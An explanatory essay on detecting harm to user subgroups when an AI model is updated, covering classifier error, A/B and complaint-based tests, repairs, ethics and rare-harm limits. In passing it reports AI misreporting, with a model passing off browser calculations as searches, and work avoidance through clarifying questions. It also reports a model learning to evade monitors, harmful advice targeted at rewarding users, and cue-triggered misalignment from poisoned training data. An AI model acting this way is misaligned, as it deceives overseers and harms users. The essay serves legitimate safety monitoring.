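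The share of correct flags varies with the data. It was about 97% on a small set of conversations chosen for signs of delusion and about 76% on excerpts from the companion app Replika. On the same 10,066 replies from ordinary conversations, the language model alone flagged 0.4%, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5%, and two classifiers that need little computing power flagged 3.2% and 3.8%. The two-stage detector should not flag more replies than the language model alone, because it flags a reply only if the model agrees. Perhaps the model answered differently from one run to the next. A monitor who reported flags as harm could be off by a factor of nearly ten.

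If the error rates are known, the monitor can correct for them:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. In the example, the formula gives (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.01%, which is the true prevalence. But if the specificity is really 98.9% instead of 99%, the formula gives about 0.12%, twelve times the true prevalence, and if it is 99.1%, the estimate is negative. Estimating the false positive rate with a standard error of even half the prevalence would require checking about four million harmless conversations.

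For rare harms it is better to have people read a random sample of the flags:

estimated prevalence = share flagged × share of flags that are right / sensitivity

Reading 1,000 flags would turn up about nine real cases, enough to estimate the share of flags that are real to within roughly a third. At ten minutes per flag, this would take about 167 hours. Sensitivity remains hard to measure, because only about one in 99,000 unflagged conversations is a missed case. Researchers usually measure it on constructed examples, which may be easier to recognise than real ones.

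### Errors that differ between groups

A classifier that makes more mistakes on some groups can create a disparity that doesn't exist, or conceal one that does.

| Group | True harm | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 1% | 1.9% |
| B | 1% | 90% | 3% | 3.9% |
| C | 3% | 31% | 1% | 1.9% |

Group B appears to suffer twice as much harm as group A but actually suffers no more. Group C appears to suffer the same amount as group A but actually suffers three times as much.

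Tamkin and colleagues found both false positives and false negatives in Anthropic's own safety classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers often flagged job seekers who wanted help with a résumé, perhaps because résumés are full of personal information. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. But this method would miss any mistakes the Claude model shares with the classifiers.

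Correcting each group's figure requires error rates measured on that group. A small group may have too few labelled cases for this. A randomised comparison of checkpoints is more forgiving, because within one group

difference in share flagged = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true difference

False positives that are equally common in both arms cancel out when the arms are compared. If the rate of harm in group C rises from 3% to 4%, the group's share of flagged conversations rises by 0.3 points, whereas the same rise in group A would add 0.89 points. The classifier therefore understates the increase in harm to group C, but it can't create a difference between checkpoints unless its accuracy depends on the checkpoint. Its accuracy can change if an update alters the assistant's style, or if the operator trains the assistant to avoid flags and it learns to cause the same harm in words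 the classifier doesn't detect.

### Running two versions on the same conversations

Operators can also compare versions without waiting for new users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Other models grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the same graders score real traffic after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

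When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

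Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report overall rates, but an operator could compute them for each slice with both the current and new checkpoints. The method tests only one reply at a time, so it can't show how users would react to the new version over a longer conversation. A sample of a million conversations is also unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in ten million.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for much finer differences. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. BehaviorBox runs two models over the same text and records the probability each gave to every word in it. It adds both probabilities to the word's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and gives them extra weight so that the embedding doesn't outweigh them. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each item using a few features out of many, then learns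 3,000 features from these combined lists.

For each feature, BehaviorBox collects up to 50 words that show it most strongly. It keeps the feature if the two models' probabilities typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. A language model names what the words have in common, and a second round checks the name. Tjuatja and Neubig still had to rewrite some names and throw out groups that made no sense.

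A comparison of versions of two families of open-weight models, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, showed, for example, that larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular. It also showed differences between models whose overall scores were almost identical.

A monitor could compare two checkpoints by running both over stored conversations, including the assistant's replies. If the new checkpoint gives a higher probability to words of praise after users describe a risky plan, it may have become more sycophantic. If it has become worse at predicting text in a minority dialect, it may also understand that dialect less well. Such changes would only be leads to investigate, because a change in probability isn't itself a harm. Further training can also shift probabilities everywhere. For example, the chat version of the smaller Llama model predicted ordinary text much worse than the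 original did. The monitor should therefore look for features that changed more than the rest.

### Complaints as evidence

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, test whether a group sends in more than its share of complaints. The null hypothesis for each group is

group's share of reports < β × group's share of users

With β at 2, a group that makes up 2% of users triggers an alarm only if there is strong evidence that it files more than 4% of reports. For an assistant, the group's share of conversations may be a better baseline than its share of users, because people who use a product more have more chances to complain.

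A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because its members are readier to report it:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If relative reporting is at most b, a group flagged at β has a relative risk of at least β/b. For example, if no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, a group flagged at β = 1.75 suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. We can't tell from the reports alone whether the assumption about b is right.

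Reports arrive one at a time, so Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, including a betting test like the one described earlier. Here the bettor wins when a report comes from the group. The monitor can raise β and rerun the test on the same reports to learn how severe the disparity is.

As in other betting tests, a Bonferroni correction for many groups does not require many more reports. An ideal bettor would need about a quarter more reports with 115 groups than with 29. In the experiments with real reports, the correction delayed alarms only slightly.

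Group size matters more. If a group that makes up 20% of users sends 60% of reports, an ideal bettor testing it alone at β = 2 and a 5% error rate needs about 37 reports. A group that makes up 2% of users and sends 6% of reports is over-represented by the same factor, but the bettor needs about 660 reports.

Dai and colleagues applied their tests to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They defined 29 groups by age and sex. They set β to 2, reasoning that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate, and also tried higher values. Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table gives the total number of reports from all groups that had arrived by then.

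| Test | β = 2 | β = 2.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate z-test | 34 | 49 | 70 |
| Betting test | 61 | 69 | 80 |
| Exact z-test | 69 | 74 | 111 |

The betting test at β = 2 would have raised the alarm on 23 March 2021. The approximate test is faster, but its error guarantee holds only for large samples, and there were only 34 reports. All the tests later flagged boys aged 12 to 17, and most did so in May, when US regulators authorised a vaccine for ages 12 to 15. The researchers knew in hindsight which side effect to examine, though in 2021 doctors' reports of individual cases might have pointed to it.

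Their second example used US mortgage applications from 2019. The harm was a rejection despite a healthy ratio of debt to income, and there were 115 groups by race, sex and age. No real complaints existed, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. These are the betting test's average results:

| Who complains | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk of first group flagged |
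|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants in financial trouble | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that were worse off even when most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm. A higher β found more severely harmed groups but needed many times more reports, so Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low β. The approximate z-test was less reliable. At β = 1.6, when mostly applicants in financial trouble complained, it needed only 271 reports, but the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

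These tests detect groups that are worse off than others, whether or not an update is responsible. Dai and colleagues point out that a group can also be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. An operator can likewise define a group as everyone served by a particular checkpoint, and compare a slice's complaints between randomly assigned arms, as Lindon and Kallus did with support calls. This comparison doesn't depend on how readily the slice complains in general, but it can still fail if the update changes people's willingness to complain, as flattery might.

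### Groups that do not complain

The same equation shows how a badly harmed group can escape notice. If its members suffer three times the average rate of harm but report a third as readily, their share of complaints equals their share of users, and the test won't flag them however many reports come in. The test assumes a limit only on how much a group over-reports, so a flag is evidence of higher harm, but the lack of one doesn't rule it out.

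Complaints can miss people who have left, haven't noticed the harm, don't speak the language of the complaint form, or don't expect a reply. Public records also miss cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a search of the AI Incident Database for incidents in which assistants encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm when US users sought support. The search found two incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because some entries describe many people at once. Even these figures are a lower bound, and no public source has complete counts of the relevant conversations.

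An operator can look for groups that under-report harm by comparing complaints with logs. If reviewers find similar failure rates in random samples of two groups' conversations, but one group hardly ever complains, that group is under-reporting. The operator could then use a lower β for that group, though this would cause more false alarms. It can also survey a random sample of the group's members, including people who have stopped using the product. The vaccine database doesn't rely only on patients, since manufacturers and health professionals must also file reports. Similarly, doctors, teachers and support workers could report some of the harms that an assistant's users don't recognise.

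## Confirming a finding and deciding what to do

Suppose a search picks out the harmed 2% in the running example, who are people writing to the assistant in a second language. In the A/B test, 1,000 of them received the old checkpoint and had a measured success rate of 80%, while another 1,000 received the new one and had a rate of 57%. The true loss is 20 points and the other three are due to chance, but the operator doesn't know that yet. If the harm could be serious, the operator should pause the rollout while it investigates.

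### From an alarm to a confirmed harm

The operator should start by ruling out a fault in the records. For example, the software may mark a task as completed when the user's last message shows satisfaction, but recognize satisfaction only in English. If the new checkpoint replies more often in users' first languages, users will thank it in those languages, and the software will count those successes as failures. To check, someone can read 50 conversations recorded as failures with the new checkpoint. If faulty records explain the whole loss, about half (23 out of every 43) will turn out to be successes.

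A difference between the people in the two arms could also explain the loss. If one arm has far fewer members of the slice, some are probably missing from the data. The operator can also compare the arms' success rates in the week before the test, when everyone used the old checkpoint. With 1,000 members per arm, chance would rarely make those rates differ by more than 3.5 points. If the people who later received the new checkpoint were already doing 20 points worse, the update didn't cause the gap.

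The next step is a retest on newly randomised users. Losses found by a search tend to be overestimates, so the operator should plan the retest to detect a smaller loss, such as ten points. Doing so with 95% power takes about 480 slice members per arm. The operator would knowingly give 480 people a version that may be worse for them, and if the true loss is 20 points, about 96 more of them will fail at their task. A betting test would need only about 70 pairs on average, but because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong, it tends to overestimate the loss. For a grave harm, exposing fewer people matters more than a precise estimate.

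Suppose the retest gives success rates of 80% and 61%, a loss of 19 points with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 25. The operator should use this estimate instead of the original 23 points.

Someone then needs to read conversations from both checkpoints, including successful ones, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. Reading 100 random conversations from each takes about 33 hours at ten minutes per conversation. In this invented example, the old checkpoint asked a clarifying question in 30 conversations and the new one in only 8, and most of the new checkpoint's failures began with a wrong guess about what the person wanted. Training probably made these questions rarer because most users dislike them. Fluent writers gained a little, while people whose requests were harder to interpret lost a lot.

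Reading can suggest a cause, but testing it requires changing one thing at a time. In another small test, the operator can tell the new checkpoint to ask for clarification whenever a request has several plausible meanings, and give this version to a random half of the slice members. If their success rate returns to about 80%, the missing questions explain the loss. The operator should also check fluent writers who send vague requests, because they may have the same problem.

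If the loss occurred somewhere in a week's 34 checkpoints, the operator can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This finds the checkpoint responsible in at most six comparisons, provided the loss happened all at once. If each update took away 0.6 points, no single checkpoint is responsible.

Finally, the operator has to estimate how many people the update affects. In a service with 10 million users, the slice has 200,000 members. If they all received the new version and each brought one task, 26,000 to 50,000 more of them would fail than with the old version, based on the confidence interval. The number of people who were individually worse off could be higher, because some members may have succeeded only thanks to the update. With success rates of 80% and 61%, the share who failed because of the update is at least 19% and at most 39%, since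 only 39% failed with the new version. A larger test can't narrow this range, because nobody does the same task for the first time with both versions.

### Choosing a response

The operator has five main options. The table uses the true loss of 20 points, and the last two rows are guesses about what retraining might achieve.

| Response | Majority's success | Slice's success | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
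| Accept the loss | 81% | 60% | 80.58% |
| Roll back for everyone | 80% | 80% | 80.00% |
| Old version for the slice only | 81% | 80% | 80.98% |
| Change the reward and retrain | 80.7% | 79% | 80.67% |
| Retrain so that no watched slice loses over five points | 80.8% | 75% | 80.68% |

A full rollback is fast and doesn't require knowing who belongs to the slice, so it suits grave harms such as the one that led OpenAI to withdraw its 2025 update. But it removes the majority's gain and every improvement released since. The fix may not last either, because later updates will probably reintroduce the same behavior if the operator leaves the reward unchanged.

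Giving the old version only to the slice produces the best average in the table. But the operator has to maintain two versions, and the slice misses later improvements unless some of its members try new checkpoints. Adam and colleagues point out that stopping an experiment for one group also ends random assignment across the whole population, so the operator has to reweight the data to estimate the overall effect.

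This option also depends on recognising the slice. With the classifier described earlier, which recognises 90% of members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, average success is still 80.89%, but the 20,000 members it misses still lose 20 points.

Serving different versions to different groups can also be illegal. Discrimination law often restricts treating people differently by ethnic origin or sex, even when the aim is to help. In the United States, for example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race, sex or national origin. Writing in a second language is closely linked to national origin, so an operator whose assistant screens job applicants would need legal advice. In the EU, operators must delete sensitive data once the bias is corrected, which is difficult if the system has to recognise the group every day. Operators can avoid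 some of these problems by letting users choose a version, or by choosing one based on how ambiguous the request is.

Changing the reward addresses the cause and can help people outside the slice. It takes time, so the operator needs one of the faster responses in the meantime. It can also overcorrect. If the new reward favours clarifying questions, the model may use them to avoid difficult work, as Cursor's Composer did.

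A limit on losses also protects watched slices from later updates, though it doesn't protect slices the operator isn't watching. The operator can apply the limit as a condition for release or build it into training, much as worst-group training does. But enforcing it takes a lot of data. Suppose the operator watches 20 separate slices with 1,000 users per arm in each, and releases an update only if, in every slice, the data rule out a loss of more than five points. A slice the update doesn't affect passes about 80% of the time, so a harmless update passes all 20 checks only about 1% of the time. With 4,000 users per arm in each slice, it passes all 20 more than 99% of the time.

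Accepting the loss can be reasonable when it is minor and the benefit is large. Adam and colleagues give the example of a cancer cure that causes headaches. An operator who accepts a loss should record who made the decision and why, and set a date to review it. The loss may grow if members of the slice start to leave.

### Repairs that spare other groups

A repair is also an update, so it can harm a different subgroup. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, showed this with image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, which are clues that usually go with the right answer but don't determine it. The classifier had to tell urban cars from country cars. Each car was pasted onto an urban or rural background, along with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matched the car 95% of the time, and so did the object.

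Without any repair, an unusual object lowered accuracy by 11 points and an unusual background lowered it by 15. One repair method resampled the training photos using labels for the object alone. Unusual objects then no longer lowered accuracy, but unusual backgrounds lowered it by 60 points. When the method had labels for both shortcuts, the object and the background, neither lowered accuracy by more than five points, but accuracy on typical photos fell from 98% to 71%. The paper's own method kept both losses below three points and accuracy on typical photos at 97%, but it requires someone to know what the shortcuts are.

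*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simplified model that adds up clues. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 3, the background 4 and the object 2. If the background is misleading but the object is right, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, which is positive, so the classifier gets the answer right. If a repair removes the object's influence, the object no longer offsets the background, so the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the answer is wrong. If the repair had removed the background's influence instead, every total would have been positive, even with a misleading object (3 − 2 = 1).

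Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers the accuracy of the worst-served group, although other groups can lose accuracy. In the example, photos with two misleading clues go from −3 to −1 and are still misclassified, so the worst group's accuracy is zero before and after the repair. Someone monitoring only that group would miss the new failures in other groups, so after any repair the operator needs to retest every watched slice, not just the one the repair was meant to help.

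Bias bounties offer a way to make repairs without undoing earlier ones. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022), outsiders submit a rule that identifies a badly served group, along with a model that does better on it. The requirement to supply a better model excludes groups that no model could serve well, such as blurry photos. The organiser tests each submission on held-out data and accepts it if the improvement, multiplied by the group's share of the data, is large enough. The system then uses the submitted model for that group and the existing one for everyone else.

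In the running example, someone could submit a rule that recognises second-language writers and name the old checkpoint as the better model for them. Using it for those writers would raise the average by 0.40 points. Every accepted repair raises the average by at least a set amount, so the process has to end.

Groups can overlap, so a repair for young people could worsen results for a group that already had a repair. After each repair, the organiser therefore checks whether any earlier version served a previously repaired group better, and if so, sends that group's cases back to that version. Such corrections were common in experiments with US census data. But only groups that already have a repair get this protection. When the researchers predicted incomes in Oregon, repairs for young and middle-aged people clearly raised the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who made up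 about 2.5% of the data and had no repair yet.

The guarantee is also weak for small groups. The paper's formula requires more than a trillion labelled records to ensure that a group with 2% of cases never ends up more than five points worse off than under the earlier version that worked best for it. That is a worst-case figure, and the method worked in the experiments with fewer than 200,000. The researchers also suggest that organisers pay in proportion to a group's share multiplied by its improvement, so a 20-point repair for 2% of people would earn only as much as a one-point repair for 40%.

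The researchers tried the scheme with 83 students in 36 teams. Those who combined their own ideas with automated searches did better than those who relied on algorithms alone. One of the most successful teams reduced the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 repairs. The first two repairs, separate models for men and women, achieved nearly all of the reduction. Later ones dealt with groups such as estate agents. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't fix errors caused by data that misrepresent a group or lack the features needed to serve it. For an assistant, each promising submission would also need its own randomised test, since stored records don't show how people would react to it.

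Another approach is to prevent the model from learning a lesson too broadly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, use a language model to split each user's reaction into separate points and compare each point with the original request. If every good answer must satisfy the point, as with a factual correction, the system learns it as default behaviour. If the point is optional, such as a request for an analogy with cooking, a separate component learns when a similar refinement is appropriate. If the point is unrelated to the original request, such as a new request for a poem, the system learns nothing from it.

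For one of the two models tested, 43% of the points in real users' feedback were optional refinements and 38% contained nothing useful to learn. Teaching the other model to apply the optional refinements by default lowered its answer-quality score from 66.4 to 64.6. The separate component also needed examples of good answers that it should leave unchanged. Without them, the model followed the instructions in 58% of prompts instead of 70%.

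In the running example, such a system might learn to ask fewer questions only when a request is clear. But the researchers measured overall quality, not results for groups of users. Learning when to use a behaviour can also go badly wrong, as when the simulated chatbot learned to give harmful advice only to users who rewarded it. The operator would have to let the system adapt to how ambiguous a request is, but not to signs that someone is vulnerable.

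### Whether gains can justify a loss

If the operator can give the slice the old version, the majority keeps its gain and the slice loses nothing. The ethical dispute arises when everyone has to have the same version, because the operator then has to trade one group's interests against another's. For every 10,000 users with one task each, the new version completes 98 more tasks for the majority and 40 fewer for second-language writers.

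Someone who wants to maximise total benefit would keep the new version, assuming that every task matters equally. Rolling it back would also harm people, because 98 tasks that now succeed would fail. If different groups lose each time, most people will benefit overall after many updates. Critics reply that the same small groups may lose repeatedly, and that a one-point better chance of success for each member of the majority can't make up for a 20-point worse chance for someone else. But maximising benefit doesn't always favour the majority. If the 40 failures were wrong drug doses and the 98 successes saved a few minutes each, a maximiser would roll the update back too.

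Others give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. On this view, the operator should roll back if a task for a second-language writer counts more than 2.45 times (98/40) as much as one for anybody else. Someone who looks only at the worst-served group would always roll back, since 80% is better than 60%. Giving the worse-off more weight is appealing because help matters more to people who have less. But people disagree on how much more weight to give, and users with a low success rate on an assistant aren't necessarily badly off in life.

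A third position is that the operator has a duty not to make anyone worse off. This also favours a rollback, however much the majority gains. Adam and colleagues appeal to a similar principle in medical ethics, non-maleficence, when they argue that an experiment should stop if it harms any group, but they warn that stopping can deprive another group of a benefit.

Applied to individuals, the duty would rule out almost every update. Even among the majority, whose success rate rises from 80% to 81%, up to 19% could fail at tasks the old version would have completed. The duty's defenders can limit it to losses the operator can foresee for an identifiable group. Before searching for harmed groups, the operator could reasonably expect any given user to gain 0.58 points, and it learned who would lose only afterwards. But if the duty begins only once the operator knows this, the operator has a reason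 not to look for harmed groups, unless it also has a duty to look.

The views also differ over a group that the system has always served poorly. If second-language writers succeeded 60% of the time with both versions, the update would not make them worse off, so the duty not to harm would give no reason to object. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would also accept the update, but would want the operator to focus on that group next.

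### Agreeing on the response in advance

An operator that settles these questions before an alarm is less likely to choose whichever answer lets it keep a popular update. The US FDA has a similar procedure for medical devices. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the company can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one, though some changes still require one.

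A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

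Generative AI may need different rules. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to seek views on topics including how to monitor generative AI medical devices once they are in use. The FDA proposes to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea but wants refinements. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. The discussion paper sets no requirements, but AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

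Operators of general-purpose assistants could write similar plans, even though most of these assistants aren't medical devices. A plan for the running example could allow routine retraining with an unchanged reward and require a new review for any other change. It could require the operator to compare each update with both the current version and the one from three months ago, and limit losses in any watched slice to five points. It could name the person who decides what to do after an alarm and set a deadline for them to act. Because second-language writers were not on the original list, the plan would protect them only if it also covered groups that the operator discovers later.

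## What this kind of monitoring cannot detect

An operator that compares versions soundly, tests every recorded group and searches for others will still miss some harm. More data and better measurement would reveal some of what it misses, but no experiment can show exactly how many individuals an update has harmed.

### Individuals who lose

Nathan Kallus's *What's the Harm?* studies the fraction negatively affected, the share of people who would have succeeded with the old version but fail with the new one. Counting them would require knowing both outcomes for each person, but an A/B test gives each person only one version and so reveals only one outcome.

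Suppose an update leaves the success rate at 50%. It may have changed nothing for anybody, or it may have made everyone who used to succeed fail and everyone who used to fail succeed, harming half of all users. Both possibilities produce the same data, so we couldn't tell them apart even with a perfect experiment on unlimited users. Kallus proves that data can determine the fraction of users harmed only if, for almost every kind of user, at least one version, old or new, always succeeds or always fails.

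The data do set limits:

lowest possible fraction = sum over slices that lose of (share of users × loss)

highest possible fraction = sum over all slices of (share of users × the smaller of the old success rate and the new failure rate)

If a slice's success rate falls by 20 points, the update must have harmed at least 20% of its members. Everyone it harmed would have succeeded with the old version and fails with the new one, so the share harmed can't exceed the old version's success rate or the new version's failure rate.

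If the overall success rate is 50% both before and after a change, and the operator has no breakdown by subgroup, the share of users harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Suppose the operator then learns that half the users are experts, whose success rate fell from 90% to 50%, and half are beginners, whose rate rose from 10% to 50%. That narrows the range to 20–30%. In a simulation by Kallus, the range narrowed from 0–50% to a single value, 25%, as the recorded traits became better at predicting who would succeed.

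Kallus also applied the limits to a French trial of job counselling for unemployed people. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. When Kallus used no information about the participants, the results were compatible with nobody being harmed. Once he took their recorded traits into account, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch must have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found, but it's impossible to tell from the data who they were.

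In the running example, the update left somewhere between 0.4% and 19.4% of individual users worse off. Returning the harmed slice to the old version removes the known loss, but up to 18.6% of users could still fail at tasks they would have completed with the old version.

The upper limit can be well above zero even when an update harms no one. Comparing a checkpoint that succeeds 80% of the time with an identical copy gives a range of 0 to 20% for the share of users who succeed with the first and fail with the second. If success were pure luck, that share would be 16%. For most decisions, the loss within each slice is a better guide.

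Better records can narrow the range, but collecting the same data from more users won't. The problem disappears only when both versions can process the same input and someone can score both results, as with transcribing a recording.

### Harms too rare to sample

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no case of a certain harm. If the harm's true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000, or about e^(−10,000p), which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. By the rule of three, if n conversations contain no case, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. For a system that handles 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 harmful conversations a day.

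If reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 from 100 million daily conversations and find no cases of a harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 cases a day. All 30,000 could involve a group that supplies 2% of the traffic. Only about 200 of the sampled conversations would come from that group, so its own limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, which is again 30,000 of its 2 million daily conversations. To be confident that the harm occurs less than once a day, reviewers would have to check 300 million conversations, or three days' traffic, without finding it. These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every case. If they miss half, the limits double.

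The limit is weaker still if an auditor needs to see several cases before noticing a pattern. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real traffic. They assumed that their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours. They found none. On those assumptions, this ruled out only behaviours more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.4 in 100,000, but it assumes that the auditor would notice a single case.

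In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) warn that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use because people use these models so much. Researchers have tried to forecast rare failures from small samples. A model's replies vary at random, so a request that gets a safe reply once might get a harmful one on the millionth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each test request, then project how the highest probability will grow as the number of requests grows.

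For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces harm once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then produce harm about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, the researchers fit this trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test set.

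Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings tested, 72% of its forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

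A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten can't distinguish 3,000 harmful conversations a day from 30,000. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful reply would have been impractical. The forecasts also depend on future requests resembling the test requests, but users may respond to a new checkpoint by asking for different things.

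*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies from a smaller sample of real replies. The researchers alter the model's internal calculations so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. With 500 replies, they can estimate the probability of a harmful reply when it is around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which an operator that trains its own model has.

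The researchers also found that testing each request only once is very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they checked only its most likely reply to each. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For one request, an innocent paraphrase raised another model's probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. People who phrase things unusually, such as speakers of a minority dialect, could therefore face a very different risk from the one the operator measured, although the researchers didn't compare groups of users.

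Outsiders can't use that method on a closed model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed only the replies of models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and as few as 200 evaluations. But they estimated how often a model uses excessive computing resources on artificially generated prompts, so their results don't show how often real users would meet the behaviour.

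More data makes rare harms easier to detect, but total traffic limits how much can be collected. In a continuously optimised system, each checkpoint handles only a few hours of traffic, and an estimate for one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

### Harms the metric leaves out

If a monitor measures the wrong thing, more data can make a wrong conclusion look more certain. Suppose an update makes the assistant more likely to endorse risky plans, and the people it harms give it more thumbs-up ratings. Analyzing ratings by subgroup will then show an improvement for those people. In practice, Claude users gave above-average ratings to many conversations that risked disempowering them.

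Better measurement solves the detection problem only for harms that someone has thought of, though an open-ended audit can extend the list. When GPT-5.1 began passing off browser calculations as searches, OpenAI wasn't yet tracking that behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later found that their automated audit would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it's only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. They also note that graders often recognise deception by reading the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing in future models.

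An update may harm people who don't use the system. If a coding assistant writes insecure code, the victims may be customers of the company that installs the code. Harm can also spread from one arm of a test to the other. If the insecure code ends up in a software library that developers in both arms use, both arms suffer equally and the measured difference is zero. Kallus's limits, like ordinary A/B tests, assume that nobody's outcome depends on which version other people receive. The operator can reduce the problem by assigning whole companies to one version or the other, but then has far fewer independent units to compare.

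### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Most slices on a watch list describe people, but a model can also misbehave in response to a cue in the conversation, such as a word, a format or a topic. The affected slice is then a set of conversations with no demographic description, and the same person may trigger the behaviour one day and not the next. If everyone uses the cue about equally often, every age group and country will show the same tiny loss.

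Training can create such cues by accident. In 2025, researchers discovered that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. One proposed remedy was to dilute the bad examples with good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this could hide the problem instead of removing it.

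In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of general questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

When the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when as much as 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When it was also told to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25% for one with 90%. Training the model on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones worked better, but the formatting instruction still raised the rate of harmful answers about tenfold, to 0.41%.

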